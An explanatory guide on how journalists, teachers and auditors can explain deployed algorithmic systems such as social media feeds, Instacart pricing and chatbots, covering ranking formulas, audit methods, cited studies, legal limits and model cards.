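# How outsiders can explain algorithmic systems in use, and what access developers must provide

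## What it takes to explain a system in use

Algorithmic systems rank social media posts, score welfare claims for signs of fraud and answer questions as chatbots. People who had no part in building these systems often have to explain them, using whatever evidence they can get. They include reporters covering a feed, teachers preparing lessons about it, and auditors, who examine a system methodically against a stated question or standard. Whether their evidence is enough depends on what they want to say about the system and on what it consists of, which is usually more than people assume.

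### More than one model

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function whose numbers, called parameters, a computer has adjusted to fit past data. Almost everyone deals with a deployed system rather than a model by itself. A deployed system includes all the models, rules, settings, data and human steps that produce results for people. For example, a welfare fraud system may include a score, a cut-off that an official chose, and a caseworker who acts on the score. A chatbot may have filters on its inputs and outputs.

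Social media feeds are an extreme case. Instagram runs more than 1,000 models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). Some rank the main feed, and others pick which comments appear under a post or which notifications count as important. In each place, one stage gathers candidates, a model that needs little computing power thins them out, and a model that needs more ranks what remains. Engineers run experiments at every stage, sending a small share of the traffic to a trial model, so two people who open the app at the same moment may get posts chosen by different models. Meta's own staff lost track of the models. Product teams kept separate lists or none, and an engineer answering an alarm had to ask around to learn what the failing model was for. The company eventually built a central register.

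It helps to follow one post through the system, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) does with the code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2025. The post is a reply by a paying subscriber whom the viewer does not follow. First, a service that merges about 35 sources has to pick up the reply. Filters drop it if it is more than 48 hours old or the viewer has already seen it. Other services attach information, such as the author's verification status. A ranking model then predicts 15 probabilities, such as how likely the viewer is to like the post or reply to it, and the system combines them into a score. It multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the original score. These multipliers are the defaults in the code, and X may run other values. If X has switched them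 on, four more filters remove posts that its language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Posts that pass every filter go into the timeline among advertisements and account suggestions.

The ranking model does one of these jobs. Someone who complains that "the algorithm" buried the reply could mean any of them. In a later release, X (2026) describes a feed in which one large model does far more of the work, but the system still gathers, filters, scores and filters again in much the same order.

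### Four kinds of claim

A behaviour claim is about what a system does, for instance that it shows more angry posts than a chronological feed would. A mechanism claim is about how the system produces its results, for instance by ranking posts by predicted replies. A local explanation gives the reason for one result, such as why this person saw this post. A purpose claim is about why the makers built the system as they did. In ordinary talk, people often don't separate these. "Facebook promotes outrage because outrage makes money" combines a behaviour claim with a purpose claim and leaves out the mechanism.

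Facebook's history shows why it helps to keep a system's purpose, mechanism and behaviour separate. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) reconstructs that history, partly from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". The stated purpose was to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. The mechanism was a formula in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. As for behaviour, by 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and divisive posts were gaining reach. If the stated purpose was the real one, anyone who inferred the purpose from the behaviour would have got it backwards. None of this provides a local explanation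 of why one user saw one post on a given morning, which would require the predictions for that user and that post, and for the posts it was competing with.

Narayanan gives a smaller example of the same mistake, the easy assumption that a malicious advertiser is behind web advertisements with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. The pictures almost certainly keep appearing because software chooses them to maximise clicks, and so few people click on any advertisement that one click per thousand viewers counts as a success.

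Journalists can separate what a system does from how it works in a single sentence. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X serves more rage-bait to people who say they are Democrats, and adds that the exact reason is unclear. But the article's opening line, that the algorithm "learns what you hate", begins to describe a mechanism.

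Users respond to what a feed shows them, creators adjust to what spreads, and the models learn from both. Narayanan therefore thinks it is a false choice to ask whether YouTube's algorithm pushes users into rabbit holes or users go there by themselves. Because of this feedback, a claim about what a feed showed is safer than a claim about what it caused.

### What the explainer needs, and what a mistake costs

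A journalist needs a claim that holds for one system at one time and helps readers see who is responsible. Blaming the wrong mechanism can let the company avoid responsibility. Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight on comments high, and posts that baited people into commenting probably did even better afterwards. A journalist who had blamed reshares alone would have considered the problem fixed.

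Educators can work at a more general level. Narayanan would like children to learn how platform algorithms work, as they learn about other civic infrastructure, and argues that the big platforms' systems are far more alike than different. A teacher can therefore explain a lot with the common design and does not need the current settings, which will be out of date by next term. But once a class has moved on, a teacher can't easily correct a mistake the way a newspaper can. Students may spend years believing, for example, that a platform has secretly suppressed them whenever a post does badly.

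Auditors need stronger evidence because other people act on their verdicts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes outside auditors' work as testing AI systems, verifying what companies say about them and checking that they comply with the law. A mistaken pass certifies a harmful system. Researchers call it "audit-washing" when audits lend approval without real scrutiny, and Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that vague methods make it more likely.

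A passing test result can also describe a system's behaviour correctly and still mislead. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that a system may satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the outputs for only the cases tested. The paper cites "explanation accuracy", a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology under which an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process behind it. An explanation that is merely plausible does not meet this standard, though people do accept such explanations.

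### Three kinds of opacity, three kinds of access

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell identified three reasons why systems such as spam filters and credit scores are opaque. Companies and governments keep them secret. Most people lack the technical skill to read them. And machine learning produces models that are hard to follow even for a skilled reader with full access.

Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or a hired expert makes up for missing skill, but neither does much about a learned model's complexity. People can disagree about how much each obstacle applies to a given system. Narayanan argues that people overestimate how hard feeds are to understand. On this account, the algorithms' goals and the data they use are simple to explain, engineers discuss the designs openly at conferences, and companies withhold mainly the details that matter to the public. This seems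 right for a feed's design but is less convincing for its learned parts, and the same essay contains a good counterexample. Matrix factorisation, made famous by a Netflix contest, takes a table of who liked which film and works out hidden attributes that would reproduce the table. One attribute may correspond roughly to "funny", but it comes out as an unnamed column of numbers, so a person could have every number in the model and still not know what the attribute represents.

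Instagram's failure to keep track of its models does not fit neatly into any of Burrell's kinds of opacity. The engineers had the skill and permission to look, but there were too many models and they changed too fast.

There are also different kinds of access, with names that are close to standard. Black-box access lets a person give a system inputs and see its outputs, and nothing more. White-box access lets a person inspect or run a model's internals, such as its parameters and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output. Outside-the-box access, a term that Casper and colleagues introduced, covers what surrounds a model: code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal tests and the staff who know about them. There are also levels between black-box and white-box access. Goyal and colleagues order these levels in their experiments, from the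 output alone, to the raw score behind it, to one internal layer after another.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum an informative audit requires. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more. Someone scrolling through their own feed has less than black-box access, because they choose almost none of the inputs.

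White-box access lets outsiders inspect the model, but much of a deployed system lies outside the model, so other kinds of access are still needed. Narayanan noted in a separate piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the code Twitter published in 2023 did not include the numbers that set how much each reaction counts, because staff change them often and store them separately. Claims about a system's purpose depend on evidence from documents and people, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) asks for incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs as well as access to models.

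### One formula, two mechanisms

Most large feeds share a core calculation. For each candidate post, a model predicts the probability that this viewer will react in each of several ways. The system multiplies each probability by a number and adds up the results:

score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a reply × probability of a reply) + …

and so on through the list of reactions. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top, subject to the filters and adjustments around the formula. The multipliers are ranking weights. They are settings, which people choose or tune with an automated search, and they are different from the parameters inside the model, although engineers call both "weights". In Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) the formula has terms for clicks and likes and subtracts one for the chance that the viewer will ask to see less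 of such content. X lists 15 predicted actions, with negative weights for reactions such as blocking the author or reporting the post.

Two hypothetical feeds, A and B, rank the same two posts for the same viewer and differ only in the reply term.

| Feed and post | Reply weight | Predicted probability of a reply | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A, post 1 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Feed A, post 2 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
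| Feed B, post 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Feed B, post 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The scores match, so the order matches. This holds for every post as long as B's predictions are ten times A's, because multiplying a weight by a number and dividing the probability by the same number doesn't change the product. An outsider who sees only the order of posts cannot tell A and B apart, however many posts they collect.

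Yet the two feeds need different explanations. In feed A, somebody has given replies a high weight, and the model predicts that this viewer will seldom write one. In feed B, the weight is modest, and the model predicts that the viewer will reply to one post in five. If a regulator capped the reply weight at 2, the first post's reply term would fall from 0.4 to 0.04 in feed A, and nothing would change in feed B.

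Knowing the weights without the probabilities is not enough either. According to Twitter's documentation, quoted in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company originally set its weights so that each reaction would add a near-equal amount to the score on average. A large weight may therefore mean that a reaction is rare, not that Twitter valued it highly. Readers of published weights tend to treat them as exchange rates between reactions. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* equated a reply with 27 retweets, though only if the figures were taken at face value, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* debunked a claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights multiply predictions about how one viewer will react, not counts of other people's reactions.

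A post that hardly anyone sees is harder still to explain. Perhaps no source picked it up, a filter removed it, it scored badly, or a later adjustment cut its score. It may also have been unlucky. Narayanan simulated posts spreading through the same network of identically behaving users, and chance alone made one reach far more people than another. In another simulation, cutting the probability that a user would see the post by 20% reduced its reach tenfold, while cutting it by 10% made almost no difference. So the size of a drop in reach is a poor guide to whether the platform intervened and what it did.

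Someone inside the company could easily tell feeds A and B apart, even without looking up the weights. Meta checks its models' calibration, the ratio of predicted to observed reactions, which should be 1. If viewers reply to 2% of posts like the first one, feed B's prediction is ten times too high. This comparison requires both the predictions and a record of what viewers did, and an outsider who sees only the order of posts on a screen has neither.

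## Testing a system from outside

Someone who sees only the order of posts on a screen can still learn a lot about a system by controlling what goes into it or comparing what comes out for different people. Outside testers run their own accounts, send pairs of queries that differ in one trait, or ask volunteers to share what they see. Some volunteers also install a browser extension, a small program in the web browser that can record or rearrange a feed. These methods can establish behaviour claims with little or no help from the company. Mechanism claims are harder to establish, and in most of the well-known studies the researchers, or the people reporting on their work, went from describing what the system did to claiming how it did it.

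### Accounts that pretend to be people

A test account, or sock puppet, is an account that a researcher runs, usually with software, to see what a system shows a user with chosen traits. The researcher gives the account an age, a location and a rule to follow, such as watching every dog video to the end and skipping everything else. The researcher then records what the account receives and compares it with what other accounts receive.

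The best-known example is The Wall Street Journal's *How TikTok's Algorithm Figures Out Your Deepest Desires* (Barry, Cart and colleagues, 2021). The Journal set up more than 100 automated accounts, each with a false birth date, its own IP address and an interest such as yoga or forestry. The accounts signalled their interests only by pausing on or rewatching videos with related hashtags or images, according to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*. TikTok began with popular videos and then narrowed its choices. It identified most of the interests in less than two hours, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*.

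That is good evidence for the behaviour claim that lingering on videos is enough for TikTok to work out an interest. The reporters went further and concluded that the algorithm gives the most weight to watching time, repeat views and pauses. According to 9to5Mac, the four signals on TikTok's official list were what people watch, share, like and follow. Accounts that reveal their interests only by lingering can't show that lingering counts for more than a like. To test that, the Journal would have needed other accounts that liked videos without lingering on them. Even that comparison would have measured how far each action moved the feed, which depends on the model's predictions as well as the ranking weights.

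Comparing pairs of accounts helps isolate the effect of a single factor. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) ran two automated accounts at the same time on one machine, each with its own internet address, to measure the influence of particular user actions and characteristics. They have to run together because a feed changes by the hour. A careful tester also runs pairs of identical accounts, because even these rarely get exactly the same posts. Suppose that identical accounts have 70% of their videos in common, while accounts that differ only in their language setting have 40% in common. The language setting then accounts for about 30 percentage points of the difference, and the other 30 are noise.

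The same method works on systems that have no feed. A tester can send a hiring tool two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, or ask a chatbot the same question once as a 15-year-old and once as a 40-year-old. Chatbots can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so the tester has to repeat both versions many times. A consistent gap shows that the changed detail affected the result, but not whether the hiring tool inferred the applicant's ethnicity or gave a low score to a name that was rare in its training data.

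### The same groceries at the same moment

In September 2025, three American organisations tested whether the grocery delivery platform Instacart shows different shoppers different prices. They were Consumer Reports, which tests products, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the newsroom More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, covering three Safeway stores and two Target stores. Volunteers joined a video call for four of the tests and sat together in a conference room for the fifth. Researchers talked them through adding the same 18 to 20 products to their baskets, and the volunteers took screenshots and stopped before paying. Everyone shopped at once, so the time of day could not explain a difference in price. The cost of delivery could not explain one either, because everyone chose pick-up or entered the store's own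 address. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in usable screenshots.

Of the products, 74% appeared at more than one price, and some appeared at five. When a product's price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23% above it. The same basket from a Seattle Safeway cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on who viewed it.

The claims so far are about the system's behaviour, and they are solid. The researchers also compared prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that Instacart was using personal data to work out who would pay more. The five tests averaged fewer than 40 usable participants each, the analysis covered only the traits in the survey, and the researchers had not collected shopping histories at the Safeway stores.

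The pattern of prices suggests that Instacart put shoppers into groups that each had their own price list. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly every volunteer fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every product. If Instacart had drawn a price separately for each product, the volunteers would probably have seen many more combinations of prices. Screenshots alone can support this limited claim about the mechanism, but they cannot show how Instacart assigned shoppers to groups, because both a random draw and sorting by browsing history would produce groups like these.

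Instacart replied that it had assigned customers to groups at random, by product category and store location. It said it did not use personal, demographic or individual behavioural data to set item prices, or let its partners do so. The volunteers' data are consistent with this. But Instacart also told the researchers that makers of packaged goods who advertise on the platform may use behavioural data for discounts and promotional offers. The researchers had recorded prices after discounts, so the denial may not cover all of the variation they measured. In one Washington store, every volunteer saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, and the researchers could not tell why.

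Instacart had a stronger objection to another number. Groundwork Collaborative had estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. Instacart objected that this extrapolated from short tests of one untypical basket to a whole year. Based on the totals in the report, the most expensive basket in each test cost between about 4% and 8% more than the cheapest, so 7% is roughly the gap between the highest and lowest totals. A household would lose $1,200 only if it was always in the most expensive group, and only compared with a household that was always in the cheapest. If the assignment was random and temporary, the differences would even out for most families.

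Instacart ended its item price tests on December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after the findings came out. It still lets retailers and brands test discounts and promotions, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices. James (2026) points out in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that a price difference alone does not establish that a company used anyone's personal data. The documents could show how Instacart formed its groups, which outsiders could only infer from more screenshots.

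### Two feeds for the same person

The Instacart shoppers could compare their prices with each other's. This doesn't work for a personalised feed, because every user's feed is supposed to be different. Researchers instead compare two feeds for the same person: the one the algorithm picked and a chronological one with the latest posts from accounts the person follows.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested Twitter's personalised timeline with 806 American users in February 2023. Each participant installed an extension that collected the first ten tweets of that timeline while a cover kept the participant from reading them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed, using a data channel that Twitter offered to outside programs.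 They shuffled the two sets together and asked whether each tweet was political, how angry its author seemed, how it made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it.

The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations, based on how much tweets in the chronological timeline vary. Tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations), were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24). After reading them, readers felt somewhat worse about their political opponents. Readers liked the algorithm's picks very slightly more overall (0.06), but they liked its political picks less than the political tweets in the chronological timeline (−0.18).

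The participants' choice of accounts to follow cannot by itself explain these gaps, because the chronological feed reflects the same choice. Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more reactions, but they could not show whether users had simply followed angry people.

Milli and colleagues argue that the algorithm favours such tweets because it ranks by predicted engagement, meaning reactions such as likes and replies, rather than by what people say they want. To test the alternative, they re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers. The new ranking contained less anger and hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. Ranking for a different goal would therefore produce a different feed, at least when there are twenty tweets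 to choose from. The re-ranking cannot show which predicted reaction lifted the angry tweets in the real feed. The evidence that Twitter ranked by predicted engagement came from the company's own publications, not from the experiment.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) got a seemingly opposite result in a similar study, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, which followed 243 users for three weeks in late 2023. Their system recorded tweets for a week, then limited each person to one timeline for the second week and the other for the third, in random order. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, but the news was less extreme, matched the user's own politics less closely and was slightly more reliable. Only the earlier study supports the claim that the algorithm makes feeds more extreme. The two don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier study covered all tweets rather than just news,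 and the platform was changing quickly in the several months between them.

### Changing what people see

To learn how a feed affects people, outsiders have to change it, not just record it. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did this without X's cooperation in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025. They recruited 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* explains that the extension they used intercepted the "For You" feed before it reached the screen, and a language model picked out posts that, for example, supported political violence or attacked opponents. The extension then reordered the feed so that one group saw fewer of these posts and another saw more. Participants knew that their feeds would change but not in which direction.

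The experiment lasted ten days. People who saw less hostility felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The effects were similar among Democrats and Republicans. The researchers compared the shift to about three years of ordinary change in these feelings in the United States.

This is strong evidence of cause and effect, but X only supplied the posts, and the researchers' own extension made the difference between the groups. The experiment therefore cannot show how much hostility X's ranking adds to a feed, or why. Headlines tend to blur this distinction. Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* names X's algorithm, but the researchers tested an altered version of it.

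Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking by using the choice X gives users between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the study was in effect two experiments, one on turning the algorithm off and one on turning it on.

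Turning the algorithm on had a significant effect on some political attitudes, but turning it off did not. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. Their party allegiance and their feelings about the two parties did not change. These effects come from the 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed, a group much smaller than the study's full sample.

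Gauthier and colleagues argue that the effect appears in only one direction because people start to follow accounts they find through the algorithm and keep following them after it is switched off. They checked this against the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Those who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, and even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. These lasting follows might also explain why researchers who worked with Meta during the 2020 election found no political effect when they turned the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had chosen a chronological feed for themselves may differ in personality from everyone else and may react differently.

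That account covers how the effect on users lasts, but not how the feed selects posts. Several hundred participants ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists 27% more common. Conservative posts may have been favoured because they attracted more reactions, because the formula rewarded something they have in common, or because somebody at X adjusted a setting. The average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one, which is consistent with selection by popularity but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

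### Do angry replies explain the feed?

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards identifying a mechanism than the other studies. It is also the source for 404 Media's report that X serves more rage-bait to Democrats. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants stated how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the security of society. A browser extension collected their "For You" feeds and posts from the accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post.

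The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be amplified (promoted into the "For You" feed). Posts about obeying rules, security and tradition were more likely to be amplified, and posts about caring for others were less likely. Finally, they compared each participant's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking by amplification, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

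The accounts people followed fitted their values fairly well (0.302), equally so for both parties, but the posts the algorithm amplified did not fit them (−0.150). The table shows each party separately and adds the posts participants reacted to in the next 24 hours.

| Match with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
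| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The first row is a behaviour claim, and a second study by the same team supports most of it. The parties differed again, at −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, but this time the Republican figure was slightly positive. The claim that the feed fits Democrats' stated values less well than Republicans' is therefore safer than the claim that it works against everyone's.

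Drawing on the other rows, Epstein and colleagues propose that users, especially Democrats, reply to posts that offend their values, and that the algorithm treats these replies as a sign of interest. It then shows users more such posts, which provoke more replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but according to Twitter's 2023 code notes, a predicted reply carried up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

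This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the mismatch itself. The researchers had 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those (6.8%) would be replies. The weight comes from notes published more than a year before they collected the feeds, and it multiplies a prediction they could not see. The table also suggests that something besides users' own reactions may contribute to the mismatch. Republicans' likes, reposts and replies all matched their values at least weakly, but the algorithm's choices for them in the main study did not. Democrats' replies were only mildly out of line with their stated values, while amplification was further out of line.

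The paper found that the posts that drew the most reactions from X users overall expressed values closer to those of Republicans, which may help explain the partisan gap. If the algorithm favours posts that are popular in general, Democrats would get a feed that matches their values poorly even if they never replied to anything. Epstein and colleagues treat both general popularity and users' own replies as possible parts of the explanation, and write that future work must test their proposed mechanism causally. When 404 Media asked Ziv Epstein about the gap, he said that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may engage more with posts they disagree with, but he declined to speculate much further.

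Some of this caution disappeared as the findings spread. In the paper's data, the posts that people liked and reposted matched their values, and likes and reposts made up more than 90% of the reactions. But Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable.

Outsiders could test part of the explanation themselves. To find out whether replying affects what users see, they could ask some volunteers, chosen at random, to stop replying for two weeks, then compare their feeds with those of the other volunteers. To work out how much of the partisan gap comes from replies and how much from general popularity, they would need X's predictions for those users and the weights it used at the time.

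After the 404 Media article appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on X that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing rage-bait. Bier said that X had therefore given the predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts the month before, and that this had cut rage-bait by an order of magnitude. This supports the part of the explanation about replies, although Bier published no data and did not mention the partisan gap. It also means that the feed in the study had changed by the time the paper came out.

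### How a sound test can mislead

Test accounts can behave in ways that few people do. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), each automated account watched about 500 videos a day. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, each simulated teenager had exactly one interest. The researchers acknowledge that real adolescents have several overlapping interests, and that new accounts may not reveal how the system treats long-standing users. They recommend using older accounts in future studies. Researchers can also make accounts behave more like people. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), a language model classified the topic and stance of each video so that an account could react as a person with opinions would. This added realism helps, but nobody knows how many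 real users a given account resembles. Researchers can therefore report what an account was shown after it behaved in a certain way, but they can't safely conclude that teenagers in general are shown the same things.

Volunteers are real users but rarely typical. Milli and colleagues' participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey). The Instacart shoppers were comfortable enough with technology to shop, take screenshots and follow a video call at the same time. Researchers can recruit to quotas, as Epstein and colleagues did, or report results separately for each group. Neither method accounts for people who would never install an extension. Gauthier and colleagues admitted only people who used X at least several times a month, and expect smaller effects among occasional users.

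Comparing a person's algorithmic and chronological feeds removes most of the problem personalisation causes, but the algorithm also affects the chronological feed, because people find accounts to follow through the algorithmic one. Milli and colleagues list this among their limitations. Gauthier and colleagues later measured the effect, finding more conservative posts in the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. A comparison on a single day may therefore understate how much the algorithm has shaped what a person sees.

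Platforms can also change a system during a study without telling anyone. If researchers compare randomly chosen groups over the same weeks, a change reaches both groups and the comparison remains fair, but the researchers can't be certain which version of the system they measured. Gauthier and colleagues say that their results are specific to one platform and one period. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that results from such audits reproduced poorly and stayed valid only for a short time, which is a reason not to generalize beyond the platform and period studied.

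Gauthier and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of working without X's cooperation. For most participants, they had to rely on self-reports of whether people had stayed on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they had, most or all of the time. The researchers could check this for participants with the extension, and the figure was 89%. X could have provided this information for everyone, as well as a larger sample.

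### Bans and lawsuits

Platforms have good reason to remove automated accounts, since spammers and foreign propagandists use them, but this also removes accounts that researchers use for testing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that TikTok banned five test accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, the bans came so fast that the researchers could not run the audit there.

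The researchers also checked the accounts' histories. Nearly all the videos that the accounts had watched were there, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used only the website. An auditor who had not checked might have concluded that likes hardly influence TikTok's recommendations, when TikTok may never have registered the likes. The researchers recommend a check of this kind after every audit, and want platforms to offer a way to exempt legitimate research from bans. In the meantime, testers disguise their software by routing its traffic through home internet connections and varying the length of its sessions, and they try it against bot detectors beforehand.

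Disguises like these can break a platform's terms of service, and American law only partly protects testers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), brought by researchers who wanted to create fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination, a federal court held that merely breaking a website's terms would not violate the main US computer crime law. That removes some of the fear of prosecution, but a company can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, accusing the group of improperly collecting the platform's data for reports on hate speech that drove advertisers away. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. Even when a lawsuit fails, a small organisation has to spend time and money defending itself.

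Researchers can lower the risk by using consenting volunteers and settings that the platform offers, as Gauthier and colleagues did. Piccardi's team presents its extension as a way to do research without waiting for a company's approval. Consent does not fully protect researchers, though. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension let volunteers share the political advertisements they saw. The company cited its users' privacy and its rules against automated data collection, although the volunteers had installed the extension themselves.

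## What developers and their systems say about themselves

A platform can close a tester's accounts, but anyone can still quote what it publishes about itself. Companies write help pages about ranking, attach "why am I seeing this?" notices to advertisements and publish long documents about their AI models. Public bodies list their algorithms in registers, and chatbots will describe themselves on request. These are often the only claims an outsider can get about how a system works. The people who write them know the system well, but they choose what to leave out.

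### Help pages and notices

A help page about a feed usually lists the signals used in ranking, such as what a person has watched, liked or followed. It also outlines the stages a post goes through and the settings a user can change. It rarely includes the ranking weights or current experiments. Feeds A and B, the hypothetical feeds with reply weights of 20 and 2, could have identical help pages. The statement "Posts you are likely to reply to rank higher" would be true of both.

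In the EU, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the main law on online platforms, sets a minimum for such statements. A platform's terms and conditions must set out, in plain language, the "main parameters" of its recommender systems, meaning the criteria behind a recommendation, not the numbers a model has learned. The platform must explain why it suggests particular content to a user, including at least the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing the criteria. Small companies are exempt.

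Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why some factors count for more than others in a feed, but they don't have to publish the weights. A platform could write that replies count for more than likes because they show that people are having a conversation, without giving either weight. Still, the article makes this explanation a legal statement rather than just a help page. If tests show that a feed responds strongly to a factor the platform didn't list, a journalist can ask about the omission and a regulator can investigate it. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

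A "why am I seeing this?" notice is a local explanation. In *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested the notices on Facebook advertisements by running their own campaigns and comparing the targeting they had chosen with the reasons Facebook gave to the people who saw the ads. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basics such as age and location, a notice listed at most one of the traits the advertiser had chosen, apparently the one that the most people shared. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a common one. If a clinic had targeted people who were interested in a certain illness and also used a mobile phone, the notice might have listed only the phone. Some notices also suggested criteria that the advertiser had never set.

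Researchers have rarely had such good evidence for checking official explanations, and they would struggle to get it the same way today. Meta has since moved much of the targeting from advertisers to its own models, so someone who buys an advertisement no longer knows fully why a particular person sees it. Even in 2018, the advertiser's criteria determined only who was eligible to see an advertisement, and Facebook's auction and predictions then selected among those people.

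### Cards and registers

The standard document for an AI model is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short sheet giving the model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card should cover more of the deployed system, such as the safeguards around the model, though companies use both names loosely. The cards are no longer short. The one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 of them.

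Much of a modern model card reports tests of what the model can do and what harm it might cause. The card can support claims about how the model behaves under test conditions, but readers have to take the developer's word for the results. It is much less useful for explaining why a chatbot gave a strange answer on a particular day, because the answer may depend on the instructions and filters in force at the time, or on which version of the model the company was running.

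The gap is wider for AI agents, which combine a model with tools for actions such as browsing the web or sending messages. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 agents. Developers had published agent-specific system cards for only four. They disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from outside testing for 23. A card for the underlying model doesn't fill this gap, because it leaves out what the agent can do with its tools.

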